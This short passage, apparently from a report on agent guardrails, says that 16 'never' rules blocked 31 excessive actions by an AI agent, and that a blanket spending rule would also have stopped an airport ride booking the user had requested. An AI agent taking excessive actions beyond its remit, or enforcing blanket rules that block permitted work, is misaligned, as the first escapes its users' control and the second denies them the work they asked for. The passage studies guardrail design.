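The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions without prompting anyone. But a "never" rule on spending would also have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride the user had requested.
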